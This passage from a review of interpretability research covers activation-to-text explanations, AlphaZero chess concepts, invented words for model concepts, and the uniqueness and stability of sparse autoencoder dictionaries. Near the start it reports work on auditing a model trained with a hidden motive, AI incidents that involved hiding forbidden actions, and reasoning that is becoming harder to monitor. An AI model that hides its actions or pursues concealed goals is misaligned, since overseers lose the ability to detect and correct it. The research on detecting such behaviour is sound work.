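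In another experiment, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, it usually failed, but it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the explanations, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

Explanations can also contain made-up claims. The text about the rhyme included a quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. False statements about the prompt are common, and further training did not reduce them. Statements about general themes are more reliable than specific details, as are statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens. But researchers measured reliability only for statements about the prompt, which they could check, and made-up claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates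 hundreds of tokens for every activation.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned away from decomposing whole models. Lindsey's December 2026 priorities favour work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because of concern that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. Lindsey cites the evidence from Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

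Another reason is that AI systems have already caused incidents that need explaining, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. They can often answer these questions about a single incident without explaining the whole network.

According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, while translating activations into text is proving easier. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that such a monitor can report thoughts the model never had, and that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a measured result.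 Anthropic's researchers take a middle course, treating the text as a source of hypotheses and checking important ones by other means, including attribution graphs built from the latents of sparse dictionaries.

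## The view that many learned concepts have no human name

Probes, latent labels and translated activations all describe a network in human words, which may not fit what the network has learned. Training reinforces any distinction that helps with the task, whether or not people have noticed it. A concept with no human name could still have its own part of the network, be active in a consistent set of situations and affect the output in a predictable way.

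Researchers have looked for such concepts in game-playing programs, because some of them play far better than people do. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised commentators and its opponent, the leading Go player Lee Sedol, with move 37 of their second game. But a program can find a surprising move without having learned an unfamiliar concept, either by calculating further ahead than a person can or by combining familiar ideas in a new way.

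### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for new concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task, contains nothing irrelevant, and can be taught to another player. They assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activations.

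AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search preferred with a worse line that it rejected. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activations at the same step of the two lines, they looked for a direction *v* that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

and chose the sparsest one. The reasoning is that AlphaZero may prefer a line because it contains more of some concept. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move.

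This produced many candidates, and the researchers kept only those that could be taught. For each candidate, they collected positions that fitted its direction, then found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more on that concept's test positions than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on random test positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

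To filter for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a candidate concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately than the grandmasters' did, no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones. Because the filter relies on games people have played, it could let through ideas that grandmasters know but rarely have the chance to use.

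### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
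|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 25% correct to 47%. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is so small. They also acknowledge that the solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would help rule this out.

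In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because of this weakness, giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight was worthwhile a few moves later. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination was unfamiliar.

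Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept still improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. People may therefore be able to learn a concept from examples before anyone can say what it is. But the direction could also combine several ideas, and a teaching experiment cannot show that AlphaZero uses them as one.

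### Coining new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose giving such concepts names. They accept that a long description in existing words might convey any concept, but think it would be too cumbersome to use, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. A new word is short and combines easily with other words. It also discourages researchers from assuming that a model's concept is the same as theirs. For example, in 2017 OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment<sub>M</sub>", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

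They tested the idea on Gemma, an open model from Google. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents that word in the network's input. Each training prompt contained the new word and came with a preferred and a rejected response. Since nothing else in the model changed, the model behaved exactly as before whenever the word was absent.

Two of the new words convey human concepts to Gemma. One replaces "ensure" in requests for a response of a certain length. In the test, Gemma never met the length requirements when the request used "ensure", but often did when it used the new word. The other word is used to request variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right answer. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new word, Gemma's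 guesses were much more varied.

A third word, "good<sub>M</sub>", conveys a concept from the model to people. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on the responses that Gemma had rated highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good<sub>M</sub>", Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not good<sub>M</sub>", it refused on safety grounds, which fits its habit of rating refusals low. On average, Gemma rated the two kinds of response 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. People can learn something about Gemma's standards this way, but the researchers had decided in advance to ask about quality, and they have not yet used the method to name a concept that nobody suspected.

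### Networks that may have no clean parts

A new word is useful only if it refers to something definite in the network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests, however, that ordinary training often produces "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, each used in different contexts. It is entangled if pieces with unrelated purposes interfere with one another. For example, a network might have no single part for counting. It might count bricks and apples with separate mechanisms, and the kind of object might affect the total.

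Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Recording one neuron's activation at every position also gives a picture, which shows everything that neuron does.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next generation from the networks that had generated them. One lineage led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard training method, until it produced a skull that looked identical.

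The two networks were very different inside. In the bred network, the neurons' pictures became symmetrical early on, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures were irregular patchworks, symmetry appeared only in the final output, and changing any weight distorted the skull in a meaningless way. To check whether the trained network had clean concepts along directions that did not line up with its neurons, the researchers examined the main directions of variation in its activations and changed its weights in random combinations, but they found no hidden order.

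It is unclear how far findings from a network trained on one skull apply to language models. A network that only has to draw one picture gains nothing from learning that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether it then develops a unified representation, but have not yet done so. Picbreeder users also selected pictures they found interesting at every step, which may help explain why the resulting network varies in ways people find meaningful.

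Their evidence from language models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. It may have learned a single procedure for adding, or enough separate ones to cover the common cases.

A network trained on the board game Othello represents the state of each square along a clean direction in its activations, but a later study that Kumar and colleagues cite found that it computes the board state with many narrow rules. One rule applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. A network can therefore have readable activations even if it computes them with many separate mechanisms.

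Later papers suggest that the outcome depends on the network and the task. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find clean parts in Picbreeder-style networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and levels of connectivity. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) presents more optimistic evidence from transformers trained on artificial sequences. In one of its experiments, which used five independent factors with three states each, representing every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each factor separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10. Real text does not divide so neatly, so the reduction might be smaller for a language model.

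### The case for shared concepts

By contrast, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of learner will arrive at much the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. For example, someone predicting how a balloon will behave learns a great deal from the temperature and pressure of the gas but almost nothing from the position of each molecule. Any learner with limited memory would therefore have a reason to track temperature and pressure.

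Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this idea for two agents that make the same predictions but explain their observations with different hidden variables. They identify conditions under which one agent's variable can always be calculated from the other's. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times. Once an agent knows the bias, the first 500 flips provide no further information about the last 500. Either half is also enough to estimate the bias. If another agent's hidden variables fully explain what the two halves have in common, they must therefore contain information about the bias, even if in a different form. The theorem still works when the conditions hold only approximately.

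However, the theorem applies only to agents that agree in their predictions. AlphaZero and a grandmaster often disagree about the best line of play, so AlphaZero could have concepts that do not translate into the grandmaster's.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence that neural networks are becoming more alike. As vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same items as similar to one another, even though one kind of model processes images and the other text. Huh and colleagues think networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

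Several papers question how much models' representations converge and what that convergence means. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), better models have more similar representations only by one measure, which counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the original measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reads their work as suggesting that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which have more opportunity to arise in larger models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations share some structure but argues that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the models are supposed to be converging on.

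Even strong convergence would not guarantee that networks break down into the same parts. Rotating all of a network's activations leaves the distances between them unchanged but alters what each neuron responds to. Models could also converge on concepts that people lack. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models become better than people at more tasks.

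Chess provides some evidence for both sides. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This supports the idea that the game makes some concepts useful to any good player. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, on a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy reached about 85% in early layers but typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that representations become increasingly alien in the deeper layers. But a probe can also fail because the network has already used a concept to choose a move and no longer needs it, or because the researcher's definition of the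 concept differs slightly from the network's, as happened with the colours of Othello discs.

### How researchers score descriptions

Human experts cannot study every part of a large model, so researchers usually rely on automated descriptions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews how these work. As in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a language model usually describes a neuron or latent from passages that activate it, and a model then predicts activations from the description alone. The usual score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. When OpenAI researchers introduced this test in 2023, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or higher.

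A low score can mean that a neuron has no clear meaning, that the description is bad, or that the predicting model used it poorly. Feldhus and Kopf note that language models tend to write overly broad descriptions, and that the result depends on the prompt and the model writing the description. The process also favours familiar concepts, because a model summarising a set of passages in a few words will use the closest existing concepts.

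A high score can also be misleading, because a few strong activations can dominate the correlation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on ten tokens that refer to Colorado, 1 on 90 tokens about other things, and 0 on the remaining 9,900. Someone who knew only the description "Colorado" might predict 10 for the Colorado tokens and 0 elsewhere. The correlation would be 0.96, even though the description misses 90% of the tokens that activate the neuron. A test that used only the strongest examples would give a perfect score. The high scores that Tigges and colleagues reported for neurons also come mainly from strong activations.

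Researchers can reduce this problem by scoring weak and strong activations separately and by including near misses, such as passages about Utah, to check whether the description is too broad. They can also use steering to check whether the output changes as the description suggests. A description that passes both kinds of test is more likely to match how the network uses the part.

### What people recognise without naming it

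*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 481 participants. The experiments compared how interpretable people found neurons and items from learned dictionaries in two networks that classify images, ResNet50 and VGG16. A neuron or dictionary item counted as interpretable if people could recognise a common pattern in the images that activated it most strongly and then identify the same pattern in new images.

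*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an earlier task of this kind. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. They could succeed without being able to describe the pattern.

Colin and colleagues found that people recognised patterns more reliably in dictionary items than in neurons, and the difference was greater in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when people judged dictionary items but not when they judged neurons, so a researcher who looked only at neurons could have underestimated how interpretable ResNet50 was.

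This is good evidence for dictionaries in image networks, but it does not refute recent claims about neurons in language models. Language models have a different design, and their neurons often need a separate description for each pole. The evidence is also based on each part's strongest activations.

### What "recognisable" can mean

When a concept already has a name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, an inspector can tell what its latent represents and search for it in a list of labels. People can also learn concepts that have no name, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero's solutions. But teaching such concepts may take well-chosen examples and an expert's time, which would be hard to provide for millions of latents.

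A concept can also be recognisable only in the weaker sense that a description lets someone predict when it will be active. For example, anyone can state exactly when the Othello rule about A4, B4 and C4 applies, but no human player would think of it as a concept. Such a description would let an inspector check that a monitor was tracking the right part of a model, but it might not explain why the model makes that distinction or whether it is dangerous.

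Automated scores measure only whether a description predicts activations, while the image experiments measure whether people can learn a pattern from examples. Neither shows that people already have the concept. A network could therefore have accurate descriptions for 90% of its parts and still contain many concepts that were new to people.

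## Whether there is one right list

A description of a network's parts could be accurate even if the network could also be divided into different parts. A canonical list would have to be unique, and its items would have to be indivisible. Most of the evidence on both points comes from SAEs, because researchers can train many of them on the same network, varying a single setting, and compare the results.

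### Splitting and absorption

The size of a dictionary affects which concepts its latents stand for. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger SAE, three latents took its place. According to Leask and colleagues, one was active on letters in base64 text, one on digits and one on base64 that encodes ASCII characters. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting does little harm if the broad and narrow latents describe the same thing at different levels of detail, but it leaves open whether the network has one base64 concept or three.

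Absorption causes more trouble because the broad latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example from work by David Chanin and colleagues. If an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", the first may stay inactive on "lion" even though it applies.

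This happens because the sparsity penalty favors using fewer active latents. Suppose the network represents "lion" as the sum of a direction for initial L and a direction for the animal. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs both to be active. If the "lion" latent's decoder direction already includes the L direction, the SAE needs only that latent, and the general L latent stays inactive. The general latent is still active on "lake" and "lemon", so a researcher who read the texts that activate it would label it "starts with L" and have no reason to suspect that it misses "lion". A latent labelled "deception" could similarly miss particular kinds of deception that have their own latents.

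### Colours, shapes and the cost of an extra latent

Sparsity can also merge concepts that have no such hierarchy. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE might learn three colours and three shapes separately, while a larger one might learn the nine combinations.

To compare the lists, suppose the six directions are at right angles and have length 1, and that a blue square produces the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. The combined latent's decoder column also has length 1 and points halfway between those two directions, so the latent must have a strength of √2, or about 1.41, to reproduce the sum.

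| | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active for a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both lists reproduce the activation perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower sparsity penalty. That is the list of nine combinations, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their strengths. An SAE with only six latents can't learn all nine, so enlarging the dictionary can make its entries less basic.

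However, the example assumes that colour and shape always have the same strength. If a faint blue square gave "blue" a strength of 0.5 and "square" a strength of 1, the "blue square" latent could come no closer than 0.75 of each, with a squared error of 0.125. The six separate latents would still have no error. Latents for combinations therefore work best when the strengths of the things they combine rise and fall together.

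In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active in language models on a noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun after an adjective, as in "This is a yellow shovel". If latents were separate, reusable concepts, the ones for "shovel" should stay active and some for "yellow" should also become active. Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, typically 20–60% of the noun's original latents switched off.

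Absorption does not seem to be the main cause, since Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to reduce it, showed broadly the same pattern. Some of the change may also come from the network rather than the SAE. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents could be detected at earlier layers, so the network may have already used that information and then stopped representing it. Even so, the latents active on "yellow shovel" are clearly not just those for "shovel" plus those for "yellow".

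### Stitching dictionaries and splitting Einstein

Leask and colleagues developed two methods for testing whether SAEs find canonical units. The first, called stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked, which suggests that the smaller list was incomplete. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice, so researchers can remove the old latents that overlap with the new one. Leask and colleagues applied stitching to eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two trained on Gemma 2.

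Larger SAEs can combine concepts as well as split them more finely. Leask and colleagues found that some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents from smaller ones, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". If the larger SAEs had only split concepts, each overlapping latent would have replaced part of just one latent from a smaller SAE.

The second method breaks latents into parts with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of on a network's activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE used an average of four of its own latents to describe each direction. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and the latent for rugby into parts including sport, Ireland and words that start with R.

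A language model that read only the descriptions of a latent's pieces picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Most of the meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2, so the large SAE seems to contain mixtures of latents from the small one.

But the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from him must lie in the other pieces or in the unexplained part. A network could also have a single concept of Einstein whose direction overlaps with "scientist" because the two should affect later layers in similar ways. The decomposition shows that the directions share structure, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 assembles Einstein from these pieces.

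### The same data with a different random seed

If there were one right list and SAEs could find it, SAEs that started training from different random numbers should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the total similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its detector and its decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and directions about 46 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.7.

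Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run will probably miss some understandable concepts.

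SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that seeds shared over 90% of their latents. Longer training improved agreement, while more latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide activations, but not a universal list of what the model uses.

However, the percentage of shared latents can fall even as the number of shared latents grows. By the reported figures, the smaller SAEs shared about 14,000 latents and the larger ones about 39,000. These figures come from different language models, so they do not establish a trend, but they show that a lower percentage could reflect more rare latents added to a common set that many runs find.

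In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined the core and the tail separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared across runs. Most latents appeared either in nearly every run or, in a smaller group, in almost none. The average latent reappeared about 75% of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents, the ones that reappeared, damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents also tended to mention surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

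The unstable latents rarely came back individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues compare this to choosing different axes for the same space. A flat field can be described with axes that point north and east or north-east and south-east, and nothing about the field makes either choice correct. In an artificial dataset with known directions, their SAEs likewise found the right region without finding the individual directions.

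This suggests that some concepts may be identifiable only as groups, which would fit the view that concepts can occupy several dimensions. But the unstable latents' region was large, taking up 59–65% of the space by one measure of effective dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. An inspector who knows only that a concept is somewhere in that region knows little about which concept it is.

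### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer the strongest argument that a right list exists. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, with *M* directions, of which at most *K* are active at a time. They call these directions and their strengths atomic features, and prove that under certain conditions the list is the only efficient one.

In plain words, their theorem needs three assumptions. A weighted sum of the directions must reproduce every activation exactly. No group of up to 2*K* directions may come close to cancelling out. And the activations must be rich, which means that every set of *K* concepts occurs together somewhere, with strengths that vary too freely for a few fixed relationships to describe them. The following then hold for any other well-behaved list that also reproduces every activation exactly:

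- It cannot always use fewer than *K* items at a time, however long it is.
- If it has the same *M* items and the same limit *K*, it is the same list in a different order.
- If it has fewer than *M* items, it must be allowed at least 2*K* active items at a time.

The coloured shapes do not contradict this theorem, because they break its richness assumption. No picture in the example is both red and blue, and every blue square has the same ratio of "blue" to "square". The nine combinations can therefore describe each picture with one item where the original list needs two. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied freely, as with the faint blue square, one combined direction could no longer describe every blue square.

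The richness condition is hard for real text to meet. With 131,072 concepts and 128 active at a time, about 10<sup>439</sup> different sets of concepts would have to occur. The theorem also compares lists that are exactly right, but every SAE is an approximation and may be far too small.

Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call the recovery principle. It covers SAEs that have fewer latents than there are concepts and reconstruct activations only approximately. If training comes close enough to the best possible reconstruction, with the right number of active latents, the SAE will still recover the most common concepts. Concept *i* is certain to be recovered if

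*p*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is how often the concept occurs, *m* is the number of latents, *T*(*m*) is the combined frequency of all concepts outside the *m* most common, and *C* is a constant. As *m* grows, fewer concepts are left over, *T*(*m*) falls, and rarer concepts pass the test.

This result requires that no concept always accompanies another and that strengths spread over their whole range, but not that every combination of concepts occurs. It guarantees only a small part of the list. Suppose concepts become a hundred times rarer with each tenfold increase in rank, as from the hundredth most common to the thousandth. Even if *C* were only 1, the theorem would guarantee that an SAE with 4,096 latents recovers about 64 concepts, and one with 131,072 latents about 362. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share than the theorem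 guarantees.

Hierarchies break the condition about accompaniment, because every text about jazz is also about music. A third theorem applies to a simple kind of hierarchy, but its guarantee is weaker, because it covers which texts the latents are active on and not their directions. For example, an SAE could subtract half of the "music" direction from the "jazz" direction and raise the strength of "music" on jazz texts to compensate. The two latents would be active on the same texts as before and would add up to the same activation. So the direction for a narrower concept may not be unique, even if the atomic theory is correct.

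### Testing the theory on embedding models

These results lead to three predictions. Peng and colleagues tested them on two embedding models, Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B and a model from Google's Gemini family. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, usually so that a computer can compare texts by meaning. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts.

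They predicted that many latents in a small SAE would also appear in every larger one. Of the latents in SAEs of size 4,096, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. The threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7, the same as Paulo and Belrose used. Matching latents by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies.

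The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts would overlap. For example, the researchers compared SAEs trained on datasets built from Wikipedia with SAEs trained on other datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had matches. They also tested principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. At most 15% of its directions had matches, and usually only about 1% did. The overlap between SAEs is therefore unlikely to come only from similarities between the texts, although principal component analysis is a fairly weak baseline because it forces its directions to be at right angles.

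The third prediction, about splitting, was that broad concepts would disappear as dictionaries grow and then come back. Suppose an SAE has to describe pets, dogs and cats. With one latent to spare, it will learn a general latent for pets. With two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, it can have a latent for each concept.

The Gemini SAEs showed this pattern for words that start with "a". The table gives the share of words with each prefix that activated the main latent for "a".

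| Number of latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing words, as expected from absorption. The largest SAE had both the general latent and the narrower ones. On average, SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents were also the best at recovering every level of hierarchies of prefixes, places and species.

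But Peng and colleagues also allowed the larger SAEs more active latents at a time, from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest. When they gave the small SAEs as many active latents as the large ones, the general latent for "a" no longer disappeared at the middle sizes. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents, which is encouraging because researchers can change that setting. However, this makes the latent's return in the larger SAEs poor evidence for the effect of size alone.

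Peng and colleagues call the mixtures in smaller SAEs "molecules". One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the *Transformers* films. The largest SAE had separate latents for these subjects. The Einstein latent in GPT-2 could also be a molecule. If so, a larger dictionary with enough active latents should separate it into its components. Leask and colleagues, however, think larger dictionaries alone are unlikely to produce a canonical list.

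The two embedding models also shared some concepts. About 11,000 latents in their largest SAEs were active on closely matching texts, including ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. That is only about 8% of each dictionary, or about 21% with a looser threshold. It is hard to say how much of the rest reflects real differences between the models and how much reflects rare concepts that one SAE happened to miss.

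### What identifiability proofs require

The question of whether data can determine a hidden list is older than SAEs. Statisticians call hidden parts identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions uniquely determine them, apart from their order and scale. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) brings many identifiability results under one theorem.

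Suppose two lists explain the same activations equally well. Under the theorem's conditions, some transformation converts one list's concepts into the other's. This transformation must satisfy the assumptions about how concepts are distributed and how they produce activations. If only reordering and rescaling satisfy these assumptions, the list is identifiable.

The assumptions matter because without them it may be impossible to identify the original concepts. For example, if two concepts vary independently and their strengths follow bell curves of equal width, a plot of the strengths is a round cloud. Rotating the axes leaves the cloud unchanged, so no amount of data can show which axes are the original ones.

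Sparsity can remove this freedom, but only if the directions are distinct enough. This is measured by the spark, the smallest number of directions in the list that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels out. Squires and Ravikumar recover the classical result that a list is identifiable if its spark is more than twice the number of concepts active at once. For example, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane have a spark of 3. This meets the condition if one concept is active at a time, but not if two are. Ordinary SAEs do not enforce the condition, so their lists are not guaranteed to be identifiable, though researchers can check whether a trained SAE meets it.

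An identifiable list is also of little use if training fails to find it. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the best solution for a simplified SAE generally misreports the true strengths of concepts unless the concepts are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two have opposite directions. The SAE reports 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest concept appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

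Here the SAE has the right directions but the wrong strengths. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this kind of problem can remain even if every training run finds the same directions. For some dictionaries, two SAEs can share all their directions and reconstruct activations equally well while using different latents for the same input. Someone inspecting the network would then have two conflicting accounts of what it was representing.

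Nelson and colleagues also prove that both directions and strengths become nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, concepts occur in varied enough combinations, and the directions that are active together are distinct. They modified SAEs to better meet these conditions, then measured how well two runs agreed on which latents were active, dividing the number active in both runs by the number active in either. On artificial data with random directions, this score rose from 0.11 for a standard TopK SAE to nearly 1 for a modified version. On Pythia 160M, the standard SAE scored 0.40 and the best modified version 0.63, but the version that scored nearly 1 on artificial data scored only 0.38. Nelson and colleagues attribute this mainly to difficulties in training. Another possible reason is that the artificial data was generated from a sparse list, and nobody knows whether Pythia's activations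 also come from one.

### When a network has too few dimensions

All these proofs assume that activations are linear sums of concepts. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when training would produce such sums. They study a network that learns to assign labels whose probabilities depend on hidden variables. The important quantity is the effective number of dimensions, which is the number of independent combinations of the hidden variables that affect the labels. It can be much smaller than the number of variables. For example, a thousand variables might affect the labels through only 50 combinations.

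Zhou and Klindt prove that if the network has at least that many dimensions, the best solution represents the label-relevant information linearly. If the variables are also sparse and the spark condition holds, sparse dictionary learning can recover them individually. With fewer dimensions, the best solution is generally nonlinear, and the variables cannot be recovered even as linear mixtures. Zhou and Klindt confirmed this in small experiments with eight effective dimensions. Nonlinear networks did better than linear ones when the networks had two, four or six dimensions, and the advantage disappeared at eight.

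The proofs assume that training reaches the best possible solution, and that each input contains all the information about its hidden variables. Predicting the next token is also a labeling task, but nobody has measured how many effective dimensions language has. If language has more effective dimensions than a model's residual stream has, the theorem gives a reason to expect distorted representations that no list of straight directions describes exactly. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap in their theory to be whether a true sparse process underlies real data.

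### What would settle the disagreement

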